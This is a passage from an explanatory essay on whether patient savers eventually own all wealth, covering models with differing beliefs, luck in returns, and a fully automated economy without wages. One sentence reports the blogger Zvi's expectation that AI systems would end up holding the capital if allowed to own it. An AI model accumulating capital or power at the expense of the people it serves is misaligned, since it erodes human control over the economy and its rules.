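|---|---|---|
| Difference in returns on risky assets | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Loss from volatile returns | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Difference in saving | +0.56 | +0.06 |
| Total | +0.84 | +0.79 |

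Optimists borrow to invest 3.5 times their wealth in risky assets, and earn the extra return that cautious investors demand for holding them. They also save more, because they expect a high return. But if optimists own nearly everything, they push the price of risky assets too high, and an accurate investor profits by betting on lower returns. Whichever type has almost no wealth therefore regains some, and both survive.

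This also protects impatient investors. With an elasticity of 1.5, a discount rate one point higher reduces the growth of wealth by 1.5 points a year. In this example, either type could therefore have a discount rate about half a point higher than the other's and still survive.

Both types survive in this example if risk aversion is between about 1.5 and 10.7. The accurate investors win just below that range, and the optimists win above it. More generally, QuantEcon shows that both types can survive only if risk aversion is higher than 1 divided by the elasticity. Under standard utility the two are equal, so the more accurate of two equally patient investors always wins.

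### When traders cannot bet against each other

An accurate trader profits from others' mistakes only if it can bet against them. Blume and Easley construct an example in which it can't, because there is only one asset. The asset doubles in value each period. One trader knows this, while another is certain that it triples. If a period is 30 years, the true return is 2.3% a year and the optimist expects 3.7%.

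Both traders have a γ of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.354 per period, or about 0.966 a year. A trader who expects wealth to be multiplied by R each period does best to save the fraction

$$\beta^{1/\gamma}R^{\,1/\gamma-1}$$

which here is R/8. The accurate trader therefore saves a quarter of its wealth, while the optimist saves three eighths. Both actually earn the same return, so the accurate trader's wealth halves each period and the optimist's falls by only a quarter. (Both shrink because they consume so much. A third trader, who sells them the asset, has other income.) The accurate trader's wealth relative to the optimist's falls by a third each period. If they start out equal, the accurate trader has less than 3% of their combined wealth after nine periods.

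The accurate trader prefers to consume early at the true return, so it isn't making a mistake. But it has no way to trade a claim that pays only if the asset triples. The optimist would pay a high price for such a claim, and the accurate trader could sell it at no cost because the asset never triples. Blume and Easley note that in a similar example with less extreme beliefs, adding the missing claims makes the optimist lose everything.

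The outcome also depends on γ. If γ were 2, a higher expected return would make the optimist save less, so the other agent would become richer. If γ were 1, both would save the same fraction, so their beliefs would not affect who became richer.

Beaumont, Culham and Kercheval (2013) study that last case in *Asset Market Dynamics in Equilibrium Models with Heterogeneous Agents*. Their investors have logarithmic utility, can hold only one stock and have no other income. Each period, an investor's shareholding is multiplied by the ratio of that investor's discount factor to the share-weighted average discount factor. Price forecasts don't enter this formula, so the most patient investors end up with all the stock, however wrong their forecasts are. Incomplete markets can keep the most patient investors from owning everything, but they can also guarantee that outcome by preventing those investors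 from losing their wealth in bad bets.

Other models with few assets produce different winners. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay studied a market with only money and one risky asset and found, according to Blume and Easley's survey, that one trader typically loses everything, but the traders' beliefs do not determine which one. In one of their examples, the loser is patient and has correct beliefs.

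Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2014), in *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, study an economy where some people know how their incomes vary and others are still learning this. In complete markets, the learners lose wealth to the informed. If both groups can trade only a safe bond, wealth shifts to the learners instead, and in a 2012 draft of the paper the informed end up at their debt limit. We would expect this if the learners' uncertainty makes them save more as a precaution, while the informed can't sell them insurance.

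Borrowing limits protect mistaken traders more directly. Dan Cao has shown that traders with wrong beliefs survive if lenders accept only assets as collateral. These traders may lose all their assets, but they keep their future wages and can use them to invest again. Rieger (2018), in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, also finds that mistaken investors survive in a model with collateral limits, though the model's recursive preferences may contribute to their survival.

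Limits on betting may be desirable. When two people bet because they disagree, both expect to gain, but at least one of them must be wrong. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank markets that accounts for such disagreement, and describes conditions under which borrowing limits and other restrictions on trade make people better off.

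## Luck in investment returns

The last premise of the Ramsey argument is that all agents earn the same return on their wealth. If returns differ permanently, the saving rule still leads to one agent owning all the wealth, the one with the highest β(1 + r). For example, an agent with a discount factor (β) of 0.95 who earns 6.2% a year eventually becomes richer than one with a β of 0.96 who earns 5%. But returns also differ through luck, which can make an impatient investor rich and can concentrate wealth even among equally patient people.

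### Random growth

Economists model lucky and unlucky investors with an equation for a family's wealth w, expressed as a multiple of average wealth:

$$w_{t+1} = a_{t+1}\,w_t + y_{t+1}$$

Here a is the factor by which a family's existing fortune grows relative to average wealth, after the family's consumption, and y is new income, such as saved wages. Suppose each period is a generation, y is always 0.2, and a is equally likely to be 1.4 or 0.2. On average, an existing fortune loses a fifth of its relative value in a generation. But one family in 32 draws 1.4 five times in a row, which multiplies its initial relative wealth by 5.4.

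In 1973 the mathematician Harry Kesten proved that a process like this settles into a stationary distribution with a Pareto tail. As Benhabib and Bisin present the theorem, a and y must be independent over time, y must be positive, and a must be below 1 on average but sometimes above 1. (Kesten's own condition is weaker, since only the average logarithm of a has to be negative. But w is a multiple of average wealth, so its average must stay at 1, and with positive new income this requires an average a below 1.)

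The Pareto exponent α follows from a short argument. New income hardly matters to a very rich family, so a family has more than x in the next generation if it had more than x/1.4 and was lucky, or more than x/0.2 and was unlucky. If the number of families above x is proportional to x^(−α), it stays the same from one generation to the next only if

$$\tfrac12\,(1.4)^{\alpha}+\tfrac12\,(0.2)^{\alpha}=1$$

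The solution is α = 2, because 1.96 + 0.04 = 2. In general, the exponent solves E[a^α] = 1. In the next table, the average of a stays at 0.8 and only the amount of luck changes.

| a if lucky | a if unlucky | Pareto exponent | Doubling a wealth threshold divides the number of families above it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | none (nobody exceeds twice the average) | – |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 13 |
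| 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The exponent in the bottom row is roughly that of the United States. New income doesn't appear in the equation for α, so wage risk has no effect on the tail unless wages have a very heavy tail. A run of lucky returns can produce an enormous fortune because each return multiplies existing wealth, whereas lucky wages only add to it.

### What keeps fortunes from running away

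Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, study a version in continuous time. Each person's wealth grows at a random rate, and each year everyone also passes a fraction J of their wealth to the rest of the population, in equal shares. The Pareto exponent is then

$$\alpha = 1+\frac{2J}{s^2}$$

where s is the volatility, or yearly standard deviation, of each person's returns. J can equally represent saved wages or a tax on wealth, as long as everyone receives the same amount. Bouchaud and Mézard suggest a volatility of about 14% a year, which gives the following results.

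| Wealth shared equally each year (J) | Pareto exponent | Share of richest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0 | 7% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.25% | 1.25 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 69% |

The inflow matters most to people with almost no wealth. If J is 1%, someone who has lost everything is back to about 1% of average wealth within a year. The outflow matters most to the rich because it makes the average large fortune grow more slowly than the economy. A 1% wealth tax has the same effect as a one-percentage-point increase in J if the government shares the revenue equally. If the government spends the revenue on something else and there is no income tax, the tax slows the growth of all fortunes equally and leaves the exponent unchanged.

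The concentration of wealth also depends on who trades with whom. When each person in Bouchaud and Mézard's simulations exchanges wealth with only about four others, a few individuals own a large share of all wealth once J falls below about 0.3% a year. *A Model of Economic Mobility and the Distribution of Wealth* (Fernholz, 2016) also finds that two opposing forces fully determine inequality. Exposure to individual investment risk raises it, and the tendency of fortunes to return to the average lowers it.

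*A constraint on the dynamics of wealth concentration* (2022) proves that if returns are random and don't tend to be lower for the rich, average labour income must grow at least in proportion to average wealth to prevent runaway concentration. The proof doesn't assume that a stationary distribution exists. In Bouchaud and Mézard's model, wages that fall behind wealth would act like a fall in J, the rate at which agents exchange wealth.

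### Concentration from luck alone

Without new income or redistribution, the average fortune keeps pace with the economy but the typical fortune falls behind. As with the coin bets in the previous section, volatility makes typical growth slower than average growth. The difference is half the variance of returns, or about 1% a year at a volatility of 14%. Most people's share of wealth therefore shrinks towards zero, while fewer and fewer lucky people own the rest.

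In *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, Fernholz and Fernholz (2014) prove this for households that live forever and are equally patient and skilled. Each household can divide its wealth between a safe asset and its own risky asset, and cannot insure against the risk. In their main case, the risky asset returns 7% on average with a volatility of 20%, and the safe one returns 3%. Households put half of their total wealth into the risky asset, which gives the total a volatility of 10%.

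If all households start out equal, the share of the richest 1% after t years is approximately

$$\Phi\left(s\sqrt{t}-2.33\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula closely matches most of the results that Fernholz and Fernholz report from simulations with a million households.

| Volatility of total wealth | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
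|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 11% | 23% |
| 10% | 9% | 18% | 46% | 80% |
| 20% | 37% | 69% | 98% | nearly 100% |

In the very long run, a single household owns nearly everything at almost any given date. This happens because the gaps between the logarithms of households' wealth widen roughly in proportion to the square root of time, so the richest household eventually owns many times as much as the second richest. But no household stays the richest forever. In a simulation at 20% volatility, one household owned practically all wealth after a little over 1,000 years, then lost its lead within a few hundred years.

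These households all earn a steady wage, but this new income doesn't prevent concentration because they can borrow against it. Fernholz and Fernholz count the present value of all future wages as part of a household's wealth, and an unlucky household can lose that too, just as an impatient household in Bewley's economy pledges its future wages to its creditors. Wages limit concentration only if households can't risk them before earning them.

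### How long luck can hide patience

Suppose two investors start out equal and their fortunes have independent volatilities of 15% a year. The patient investor's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster, which is about the difference between discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95. After t years, the expected gap between the logarithms of their wealth is 0.01t, and the standard deviation of that gap is 0.15√(2t). The two are equal when

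$$t=\frac{2\times0.15^2}{0.01^2}=450\text{ years}$$

Even then, the less patient investor has a 16% chance of being richer. If patience added only 0.1 percentage points to growth, the same calculation would give 45,000 years.

Diversification greatly shortens this time. Splitting a fortune equally among n independent, equally volatile assets divides the variance of its return by n. If each asset has a volatility of 15%, holding nine reduces the fortune's volatility to 5%, and holding a hundred reduces it to 1.5%.

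| Volatility of each fortune | Years until the patience gap equals one standard deviation | Chance that the patient investor is richer after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,800 | 59% |
| 15% | 450 | 68% |
| 5% | 50 | 92% |
| 1.5% | 4.5 | nearly 100% |

Two investors who hold the same index fund earn the same returns, so luck doesn't affect their relative wealth, even if the fund is volatile. The more patient one pulls ahead from the start. Diversification also speeds up growth by reducing volatility. Volatility of 15% lowers long-run growth by half the variance, or about 1.1 points a year. That is slightly more than an investor gains from having a β of 0.96 instead of 0.95, so with the same average return, a fully diversified investor with the lower β would outgrow an undiversified one with the higher β.

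Luck matters much less for large groups than for individuals. Suppose half of all families are patient, their fortunes grow one percentage point a year faster than the others', and every family saves 0.5% of average wealth from its wages each year. The patient half then own 81% of wealth in the stationary distribution, whatever the volatility, because good and bad luck average out within each half. At 15% volatility, the Pareto exponent is 1.3 among patient families and 2.2 among the others, so nearly all the largest fortunes belong to patient families. Luck largely determines which patient families are rich. The impatient half still own some wealth because they keep saving from their wages.

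Without new income, wealth ends up in so few hands that luck no longer averages out. An impatient family may then own nearly everything for centuries, so luck can keep wealth from the most patient families without making it any less concentrated. If the number of families is fixed, the most patient still end up with nearly all the wealth eventually, because the effect of patience grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only in proportion to the square root of time.

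### Evidence on unequal returns

Many households are poorly diversified. In 2001, main homes made up 28% of household wealth in the United States and private businesses another 27%, according to data cited in *The Distribution of Wealth and Fiscal Policy in Economies with Finitely Lived Agents* (Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu, 2011). The return on an individual house has a volatility of about 14% to 15% a year. Private businesses are riskier still. Households with at least half their net worth in such businesses own 75% of all private business equity. *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth* (Fargione, Lehman and Polasky, 2011) also notes that entrepreneurs put more of their wealth into their own companies than economic models commonly assume.

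In the model that Benhabib and colleagues build on this evidence, each generation of a family draws a rate of return and a wage at birth and keeps both for life. Parents leave bequests because they enjoy giving. A family's wealth then follows the random growth equation from one generation to the next, and the families in the Pareto tail are those with a long run of high returns. The calibrated model matches the US wealth distribution well. Taxes on capital income and estates make the tail thinner because they reduce what a family can accumulate during a lucky run.

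Children may also inherit some of their parents' ability or opportunity to earn high returns. In the earlier example where a is 1.4 or 0.2, suppose each generation has a 60% chance, instead of 50%, of having the same a as its parents. The Pareto exponent then falls from 2.0 to 1.4, so even weak inheritance of returns has a large effect on the biggest fortunes.

Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues measured returns directly in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (2020), using tax records for everyone in Norway from 2004 to 2015. Weighted by wealth, the average real return on net worth was 3.8% a year, with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points. People at the 90th percentile of wealth earned 18 percentage points more than people at the 10th, or 10 points more after tax. Debt explains part of this gap, since people who owe more than they own tend to have negative returns.

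Fagereng and colleagues found that some of these differences persist, which is the most important finding for the Ramsey argument. The persistent differences between individuals had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points a year after accounting for wealth, risk and other characteristics. A permanent advantage of 1.1 points is enough for an investor with a β of 0.95 to match one with a β of 0.96. Unless patient people also tend to earn higher returns, differences in returns could easily outweigh moderate differences in patience.

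How much of this is skill remains uncertain. Laurent Bach, Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini found in Swedish data that the rich earn higher returns mainly because they take more risk. Fagereng and colleagues agree that risk matters, but also find persistent differences in the interest people earn on insured bank deposits, where risk should play no part. Returns are also correlated between parents and children, but the children of parents with the very highest returns tend to have returns closer to the average.

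*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses these estimates in a simulation where households' returns differ by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each year, 92% of any difference carries over to the next, so an advantage takes about eight years to halve. Because good years come in runs, fortunes spread in the long run as much as they would if returns were independent each year with a volatility of about 24%. In the version without redistributive taxes, the richest 1% own about 24% of wealth. Saving by wage earners prevents runaway concentration, and poor newcomers replace households that die.

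### How slowly the tail changes

Random growth can explain why wealth has a Pareto tail, but it has trouble explaining rapid changes in that tail. Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016), in *The Dynamics of Inequality*, show this for income and state that the same criticism applies to wealth. In the simplest case, with a lower limit on wealth and no deaths, the distribution approaches its new shape at a yearly rate of

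$$\frac{s^2\alpha^2}{8}$$

With a volatility of 15% and an exponent of 1.5, the remaining distance takes about 110 years to halve.

Gabaix and colleagues' calibration for incomes includes retirement after an average of 30 years, which speeds up the adjustment. The overall distribution then closes half the gap in about 20 years and average income does so in about 40 years, but measures that depend most on the very top take up to 100 years. The Pareto exponent for incomes in the United States fell from about 2.6 in 1973 to 1.5 in 2012. When Gabaix and colleagues raised the volatility of incomes in the model from 10% to 16%, the exponent hardly moved at first.

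They conclude that rapid change requires either a group of people whose incomes grow much faster than average for a time, or shocks that favour those already at the top. Kasa and Lei's *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Dynamics of Inequality* applies a version of the second explanation to wealth. In their model, investors don't know exactly how uncertain their returns are, and wealthier investors put a larger share of their money into uncertain assets with higher average returns. This amplifies inequality and makes it adjust faster.

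### When the rich put more effort into investing

Returns may also rise with wealth because richer people have more to gain from putting effort into managing their investments. Best and Dogra (2023), in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, give the example of someone who could earn 5 percentage points more by managing their investments full-time. The extra return would be $50 million a year on a fortune of $1 billion, but only $500 on savings of $10,000.

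Their model has no luck and no differences in patience. Households divide their time between working for a wage and managing their own capital, and more management raises the return. A household with little capital earns a return below its discount rate, so it runs down its savings. In the resulting steady state, most people own nothing and work full-time, while a small minority own all the capital and manage it full-time. A steady state with equal wealth may also exist, but it is unstable, and even a tiny group of rich households can upset it.

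Inequality is higher when management adds less to returns. Suppose that managing a fortune full-time means giving up a wage of $50,000. Doing so is worthwhile for anyone with more than $1 million if it adds 5 percentage points to the return, but only for those with more than $10 million if it adds half a point. In an economy with $200,000 of capital per person, at most 20% of people can own $1 million each, and at most 2% can own $10 million. Best and Dogra find that cheaper and better financial services can increase long-run inequality in the same way, though they leave open how much this contributed to the rise in US wealth inequality.

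The mechanism can also keep a less patient household richer than a more patient one. If full-time managers earn 5.3% and passive investors earn 4%, a rich household with a discount rate of 5.3% keeps its fortune by earning the higher return, while a poor household with a discount rate of 4.2% earns the lower return and runs down its savings.

But when the difference in returns is small, this process is very slow. If everyone is equally patient and has logarithmic utility, and passive investors earn 0.1 percentage points less than managers, passive investors' consumption falls by about 0.1% a year and takes about 700 years to halve. If there is no difference, the model becomes the standard growth model, in which equally patient households can keep whatever wealth they start with.

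## What happens when wages disappear

In nearly every model so far, a household with no capital still earns a wage. In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that households will lose this protection once machines can do all work. The economist Thomas Piketty had claimed in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit even under ordinary capitalism. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital has raised wages and lowered returns, but probably right about an automated future.

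### Which brakes need wages

In Becker's economy, wages are all that impatient households live on. Without them, capital dominance would imply consumption dominance.

Wages also give each generation a fresh start, which kept the patient half from owning everything in the retirement example. Without wages, young people own only what older people give them, and differences in saving accumulate from one generation to the next. Trammell and Patel expect the old to become vastly richer than the young unless parents hand over wealth much earlier.

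New income also lets people who have lost everything build wealth again, and without it random returns concentrate wealth far more. People no longer save as a precaution against wage risk either, because nobody has a wage to lose.

Returns fall as capital outgrows labour, which both helps and hurts impatient households. It limits how rich patient households become and gives large savers a reason to save less, but it also leads impatient households to run down their capital. If returns never fell, patient households would grow richer forever, but impatient ones might too.

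Several of the conditions that limit the concentration of wealth don't depend on wages. Division among heirs still dilutes fortunes, and investors with mistaken beliefs still lose their bets. If people become less patient as they consume more, that also limits concentration, and high returns strengthen the effect. The two agents who settled at consumption levels of 4 and 2 when the interest rate was 5% would settle at 19 and 17 if it were 20%, so the ratio between them would fall from 2 to about 1.1.

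### When capital can replace labour

Economists call capital and labour gross complements if accumulating capital lowers its share of total income, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. Which of the two they are depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use σ% more capital per worker. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The production function used so far, K^0.36 × L^0.64, is the borderline case, in which σ is 1 and the shares never change. A more general version is

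$$Y=\left[0.36\,K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+0.64\,L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

The table applies it to the two-household example without borrowing. The units in which we measure capital affect the exact figures but not the pattern.

| Elasticity (σ) | Long-run interest rate | Capital per worker | Capital's share of income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 2.2 | 20% | 0.99 |
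| 1 | 6.4% | 6.0 | 36% | 1.22 |
| 1.5 | 6.4% | 31.7 | 64% | 2.03 |
| 2 | 8.0% | grows forever | approaches 100% | grows forever |

When σ is above 1, the marginal product of capital never falls below 0.36^(σ/(σ−1)), however much capital there is. If σ is 2, this minimum is 13%, or 8% after depreciation. That is higher than the patient household's discount rate of 6.4%, so the household never stops saving. In the long run its wealth grows by about 1.5% a year and wages grow by about 0.7%. The impatient household, whose discount rate is 9.9%, owns no capital and lives on its wages, which keep rising but become a negligible share of total income.

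Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general model. Labour's share of income goes to zero, even without technical progress, if robots can in effect reproduce themselves, some households are patient enough, and certain other conditions hold. Real wages may still rise indefinitely.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) thinks these conditions are demanding. He points out that easy substitution is not enough to make labour's share vanish. Unless labour becomes worthless, the return on capital must also stay above depreciation plus savers' discount rate, however much capital accumulates. Otherwise accumulation stops while labour still earns something, as in the table's third row. In this example, σ would have to exceed about 1.9 for capital to grow forever.

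Albrecht adds that rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner. If depreciation rose from 5% to 7% a year, growth would stop even with a σ of 2. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year. Cheaper robots would instead support growth, because each unit of saving would buy more of them.

Most past evidence suggests that σ is low. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They expect this to change when robots can operate and build other robots. But labour's share of income may vanish even if tasks remain complements. Improving the machines in already automated tasks makes those tasks cheaper, so spending shifts towards tasks that still need people. Automating more tasks leaves fewer that need people. In *Data-Driven Automation*, the second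 effect outweighs the first, and capital's share approaches 100%.

### Growth from capital alone

In the simplest model of full automation, output is proportional to capital:

$$Y = AK$$

Machines do everything that workers used to do, so nobody earns a wage, and doubling the number of machines doubles output. If each machine produces A and depreciates at rate δ, the return is always r = A − δ. If returns compound continuously and utility is logarithmic, a household's wealth grows at the rate r − ρ, where ρ is its discount rate.

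Suppose two households start with equal wealth and have discount rates of 1% and 5%. The table shows the factor by which each household's wealth grows over 50 years at different returns.

| Return on capital | Patient household (ρ = 1%) | Impatient household (ρ = 5%) | Ratio of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13,400 | 1,800 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 90 | 12 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 7.4 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 3% | 2.7 | 0.37 | 7.4 |
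| 1% | 1 | 0.14 | 7.4 |

(With yearly compounding, the top row would read about 5,500 and 790.) The ratio doesn't depend on the return, so the impatient household's share falls from 50% to 12% in every row, and to below 2% after a century. But in the 20% row, the impatient household also becomes 1,800 times richer, which is hard to call an absolute loss.

Growth can only multiply what a household already owns. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so even 1,800-fold growth would not give them any wealth. In Becker's economy, these would be the impatient households, who sold all their capital while they could still rely on a wage.

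A household that saw the change coming would need only a small buffer. Suppose an impatient household has saved 2.6 years of wages as a precaution, as in the earlier example, when wages disappear and returns jump to 20%. At first it can consume only 28% of its old wage, but its consumption grows by about 9% a year and passes the old wage after 14 or 15 years.

### How the impatient could still become poor

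A household with capital becomes poorer in absolute terms if the return is below its discount rate, as in the table's last two rows. This could happen after a long boom, because machines need land, energy and minerals, and returns fall again if these become scarce. The patient household keeps saving until the return reaches its discount rate of 1%. The impatient household's wealth then shrinks by 4% a year, so it loses an 1,800-fold gain in about 190 years. Without wages to stop the decline, the patient household ends up owning both the land and the machines.

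Trammell and Patel expect this to take a long time, since natural resources now earn only about 5% of global income. They think that share would approach 100% only near the limits of technology, once people had filled the world with solar panels and robot factories.

Rising prices for scarce goods could harm impatient households even while returns are still high. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* predicts that anything a richer population can't make more of, such as land on Earth, will soar in price. If all households spend the same fraction of their budgets on land, each household's share of the land equals its share of total spending. With logarithmic utility, households spend a fraction of their wealth equal to their discount rate, so the impatient household at first spends five times as much as the patient one and occupies 83% of the land. Its share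 falls below half after 40 years and below 5% after about 114 years. By then it can buy millions of times as many manufactured goods as it could at the start. Spending more of its budget on land would delay the decline but not prevent it.

For goods in fixed supply, a relative loss is therefore also an absolute loss. This does little harm if the goods are luxuries, like famous paintings, but if people need them to live, a household could become very rich in machines and still be unable to afford a home.

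### Trammell and Patel's premises

Trammell and Patel start from full automation, meaning that machines can produce every good or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. If everyone owned a share of the same fund containing all capital, the Gini coefficient of income in the United States would then rise from 0.42 to 0.75, the current figure for wealth. They expect an even larger rise, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which play almost no part in building robots. They put the Gini coefficient for shares in public companies well above 0.9.

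If wages disappeared and everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, inequality would stay at a high level, which Trammell and Patel illustrate with a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The highest on record for income is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. An essay described on Astral Codex Ten predicts that inequality would stay fixed in this way because everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers. In Trammell and Patel's argument, inequality grows only if households differ in their saving rates or returns.

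Without wages, any lasting difference in saving is enough to concentrate wealth, as in the model of growth from capital alone. Trammell and Patel note that the rich have historically saved more but don't try to explain why. This difference may not last if patience changes from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation of a family lasts 30 years and has a discount rate of 1% or 5% at random. No family then has a permanent advantage, but without wages these changes spread fortunes as much as random investment returns with a volatility of 11% a year would. If all families start out equal, the richest 1% own roughly 55% of wealth after 500 years. Trammell and Patel argue that a family in an automated economy could hardly ever recover from a spendthrift generation, whereas in the Krusell and Smith model it can rebuild its fortune from wages.

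Returns may differ because the best investments are closed to small savers. In the United States, the share of corporate capital in privately held firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel expect this trend to continue as more of a firm's value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess, though they concede that AI could reverse the trend by making such firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool. Even a small lasting gap in returns could matter as much as a difference in patience. Today, new entrepreneurs displace old fortunes, but this would stop once the entrepreneurs were machines that investors own.

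Finally, fortunes must survive. Wars and spendthrift heirs have broken up many, and Trammell and Patel expect stable governments and family trusts to prevent more of these losses. The law requires most American charitable foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, which would slowly shrink the foundation in the earlier example. But at a return of 20%, it would still grow by about 15% a year after the payout.

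### Demand for human work

People may want some things only from other people, such as concerts and sport. Trammell examined this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), using the utility function

$$u = 10\left(1-e^{-K}\right)+\left(1-e^{-L}\right)$$

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is human work, both per person. Machines can provide up to 10 units of utility and human work at most 1. But only a limited amount of human work is available, while machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing. If L stays at 1, labour's share of spending is 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Even a mild preference for human work could therefore keep labour's share high.

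Trammell nevertheless expects the share to fall towards zero. One reason is that enjoying human work takes time. Someone who finds machine-made entertainment much better may not want to spend an evening at a concert even if the ticket is free. Another is that inventors keep creating new things for people to want. Nobody else could sell Coca-Cola Original, but its share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% because other firms kept developing alternatives. People can also spend their money on other scarce things instead of labour. Mining makes up 1.2% of American output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%.

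The Ramsey argument gives another reason why labor's share of income could fall. As wealth passes to the people who most want to accumulate it, their tastes have more effect on total demand. If they compete for status by owning more capital rather than by hiring people, such as musicians, demand for human work falls. In principle, two such people could drive capital's share of income to 100%.

These are mostly arguments from analogy, and Trammell grants that people may keep paying to watch human athletes. If they do, impatient households could still live on wages, as in Becker's economy, though unequally if a few stars earned most of the money. Trammell also distinguishes labour's share of income from the level of wages, which could rise even as the share disappears, because people would still have a comparative advantage in some work.

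### Whether ownership lasts, and whether shares matter

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but thinks they also assume, without saying so, that humans will remain the main owners of capital, that they will manage it sensibly in a world of more capable minds, and that their property will be respected even when it amounts to whole galaxies. Zvi expects AI systems to end up with the capital if they are allowed to own it.

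Trammell and Patel present their essay as exploring what follows if Piketty's model holds, but they defend one of the disputed premises, that democratic control can survive when labour is no longer needed. They suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because technology could enable many of them to do great damage. A commenter on the essay replies that biological weapons are a greater threat to people than to a state run by machines.

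Insecure property would limit how long patient households can gain on impatient ones, though it would not protect the impatient. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that existing claims become worthless and what people receive no longer depends on what they saved. Property then lasts 20 years on average. Over 20 years, the wealth of a household with a discount rate of 1% grows by a factor of only 2.2 relative to that of a household with a discount rate of 5%.

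Zvi also doubts that inequality would matter much amid such abundance, and would be happy with a thousandfold gain in wealth and an end to ageing while other people own galaxies. The 1,800-fold gain calculated above supports this view for anyone who owns capital when wages disappear and mainly wants things that machines can make. People who start with nothing would not share in that gain, and Zvi accepts that they would need government transfers or charity. Zvi also accepts that great wealth can buy political power. Because power is relative, a household that grows 1,800 times richer may still lose its influence over the rules that protect its property.

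### Four models from 2026

The results of four models published in 2026 depend heavily on what each assumes about saving. In two of the models, the distribution of wealth stabilizes, but wages never disappear in either.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) studies households that are equally patient and save partly because they can't insure against losing their skills. Machines replace the tasks of low-skilled workers and make high-skilled workers more productive. Wealth reaches a stationary distribution, as in other models of uninsured risk. In the optimistic scenario, automation raises total consumption by 18%, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17% less. In the pessimistic scenario, machines become obsolete faster, workers find it harder to gain skills, and total consumption falls by about half. Bayraktar chose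 many of these assumptions to illustrate possibilities and did not estimate them from data.

In Wossnig's simulation, households save 15% of their wages and 65% of their income from capital, before a small adjustment for wealth. Machines eventually do about 95% of tasks, but capital and labour remain complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. Without taxes, the Gini coefficient of wealth settles at about 0.63, close to its starting value of 0.6, partly because wage earners keep saving. But ownership diverges between countries. If a country pays foreign firms to use their AI, foreigners gradually acquire about 70% of its capital.

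Human labour can become unnecessary in the other two models, but neither model determines who ends up owning the capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, leave households' preferences unspecified and assume that they save enough to sustain growth. Once AI replaces human thinking, the scarce input is the hardware that AI runs on, including computers and robots, so capital's share of income approaches 100%. They also assume that inequality in capital ownership stays constant. Income inequality rises until it matches that level, but the model can't show whether patient owners come to own a larger share of the capital.

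In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, people save a fixed fraction of each kind of income, and "artificial labour" replaces workers but accumulates like capital. Automation breaks away when savings from capital and artificial-labour income can pay for all further automation. Suppose owners save 30% of this income and continued automation costs 20% of output. Breakaway then occurs once human labour's share of income falls to a third. Automation can then continue without workers' savings, even though workers still earn a substantial income. The model does not track individual households, so it cannot show whether their wealth converges.

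None of the four models combines permanent differences in patience with an economy without wages, so none directly tests the Ramsey argument in that setting.

### A substitute for the wage floor

Taxes and transfers could partly replace wages. A universal basic income would give newcomers something to save from, and at high returns even a small amount could grow quickly. But a fixed payment would soon become negligible in a fast-growing economy, so Growiec and colleagues recommend linking it to the amount of capital. They also discuss universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital, so it grows automatically.

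Like wages in Becker's economy, such payments can protect consumption without spreading ownership. Trammell and Patel note that capital would become completely concentrated in the long run even if a flat consumption tax funded equal transfers to everyone. The protection also depends on keeping people from selling their future payments. Growiec and colleagues say that people should not be able to transfer their universal basic capital. If they could, impatient households would want to sell it for the same reason they pledge their future wages in Bewley's economy, and they could again end up with nothing.

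## Which of these conditions would bind AI agents

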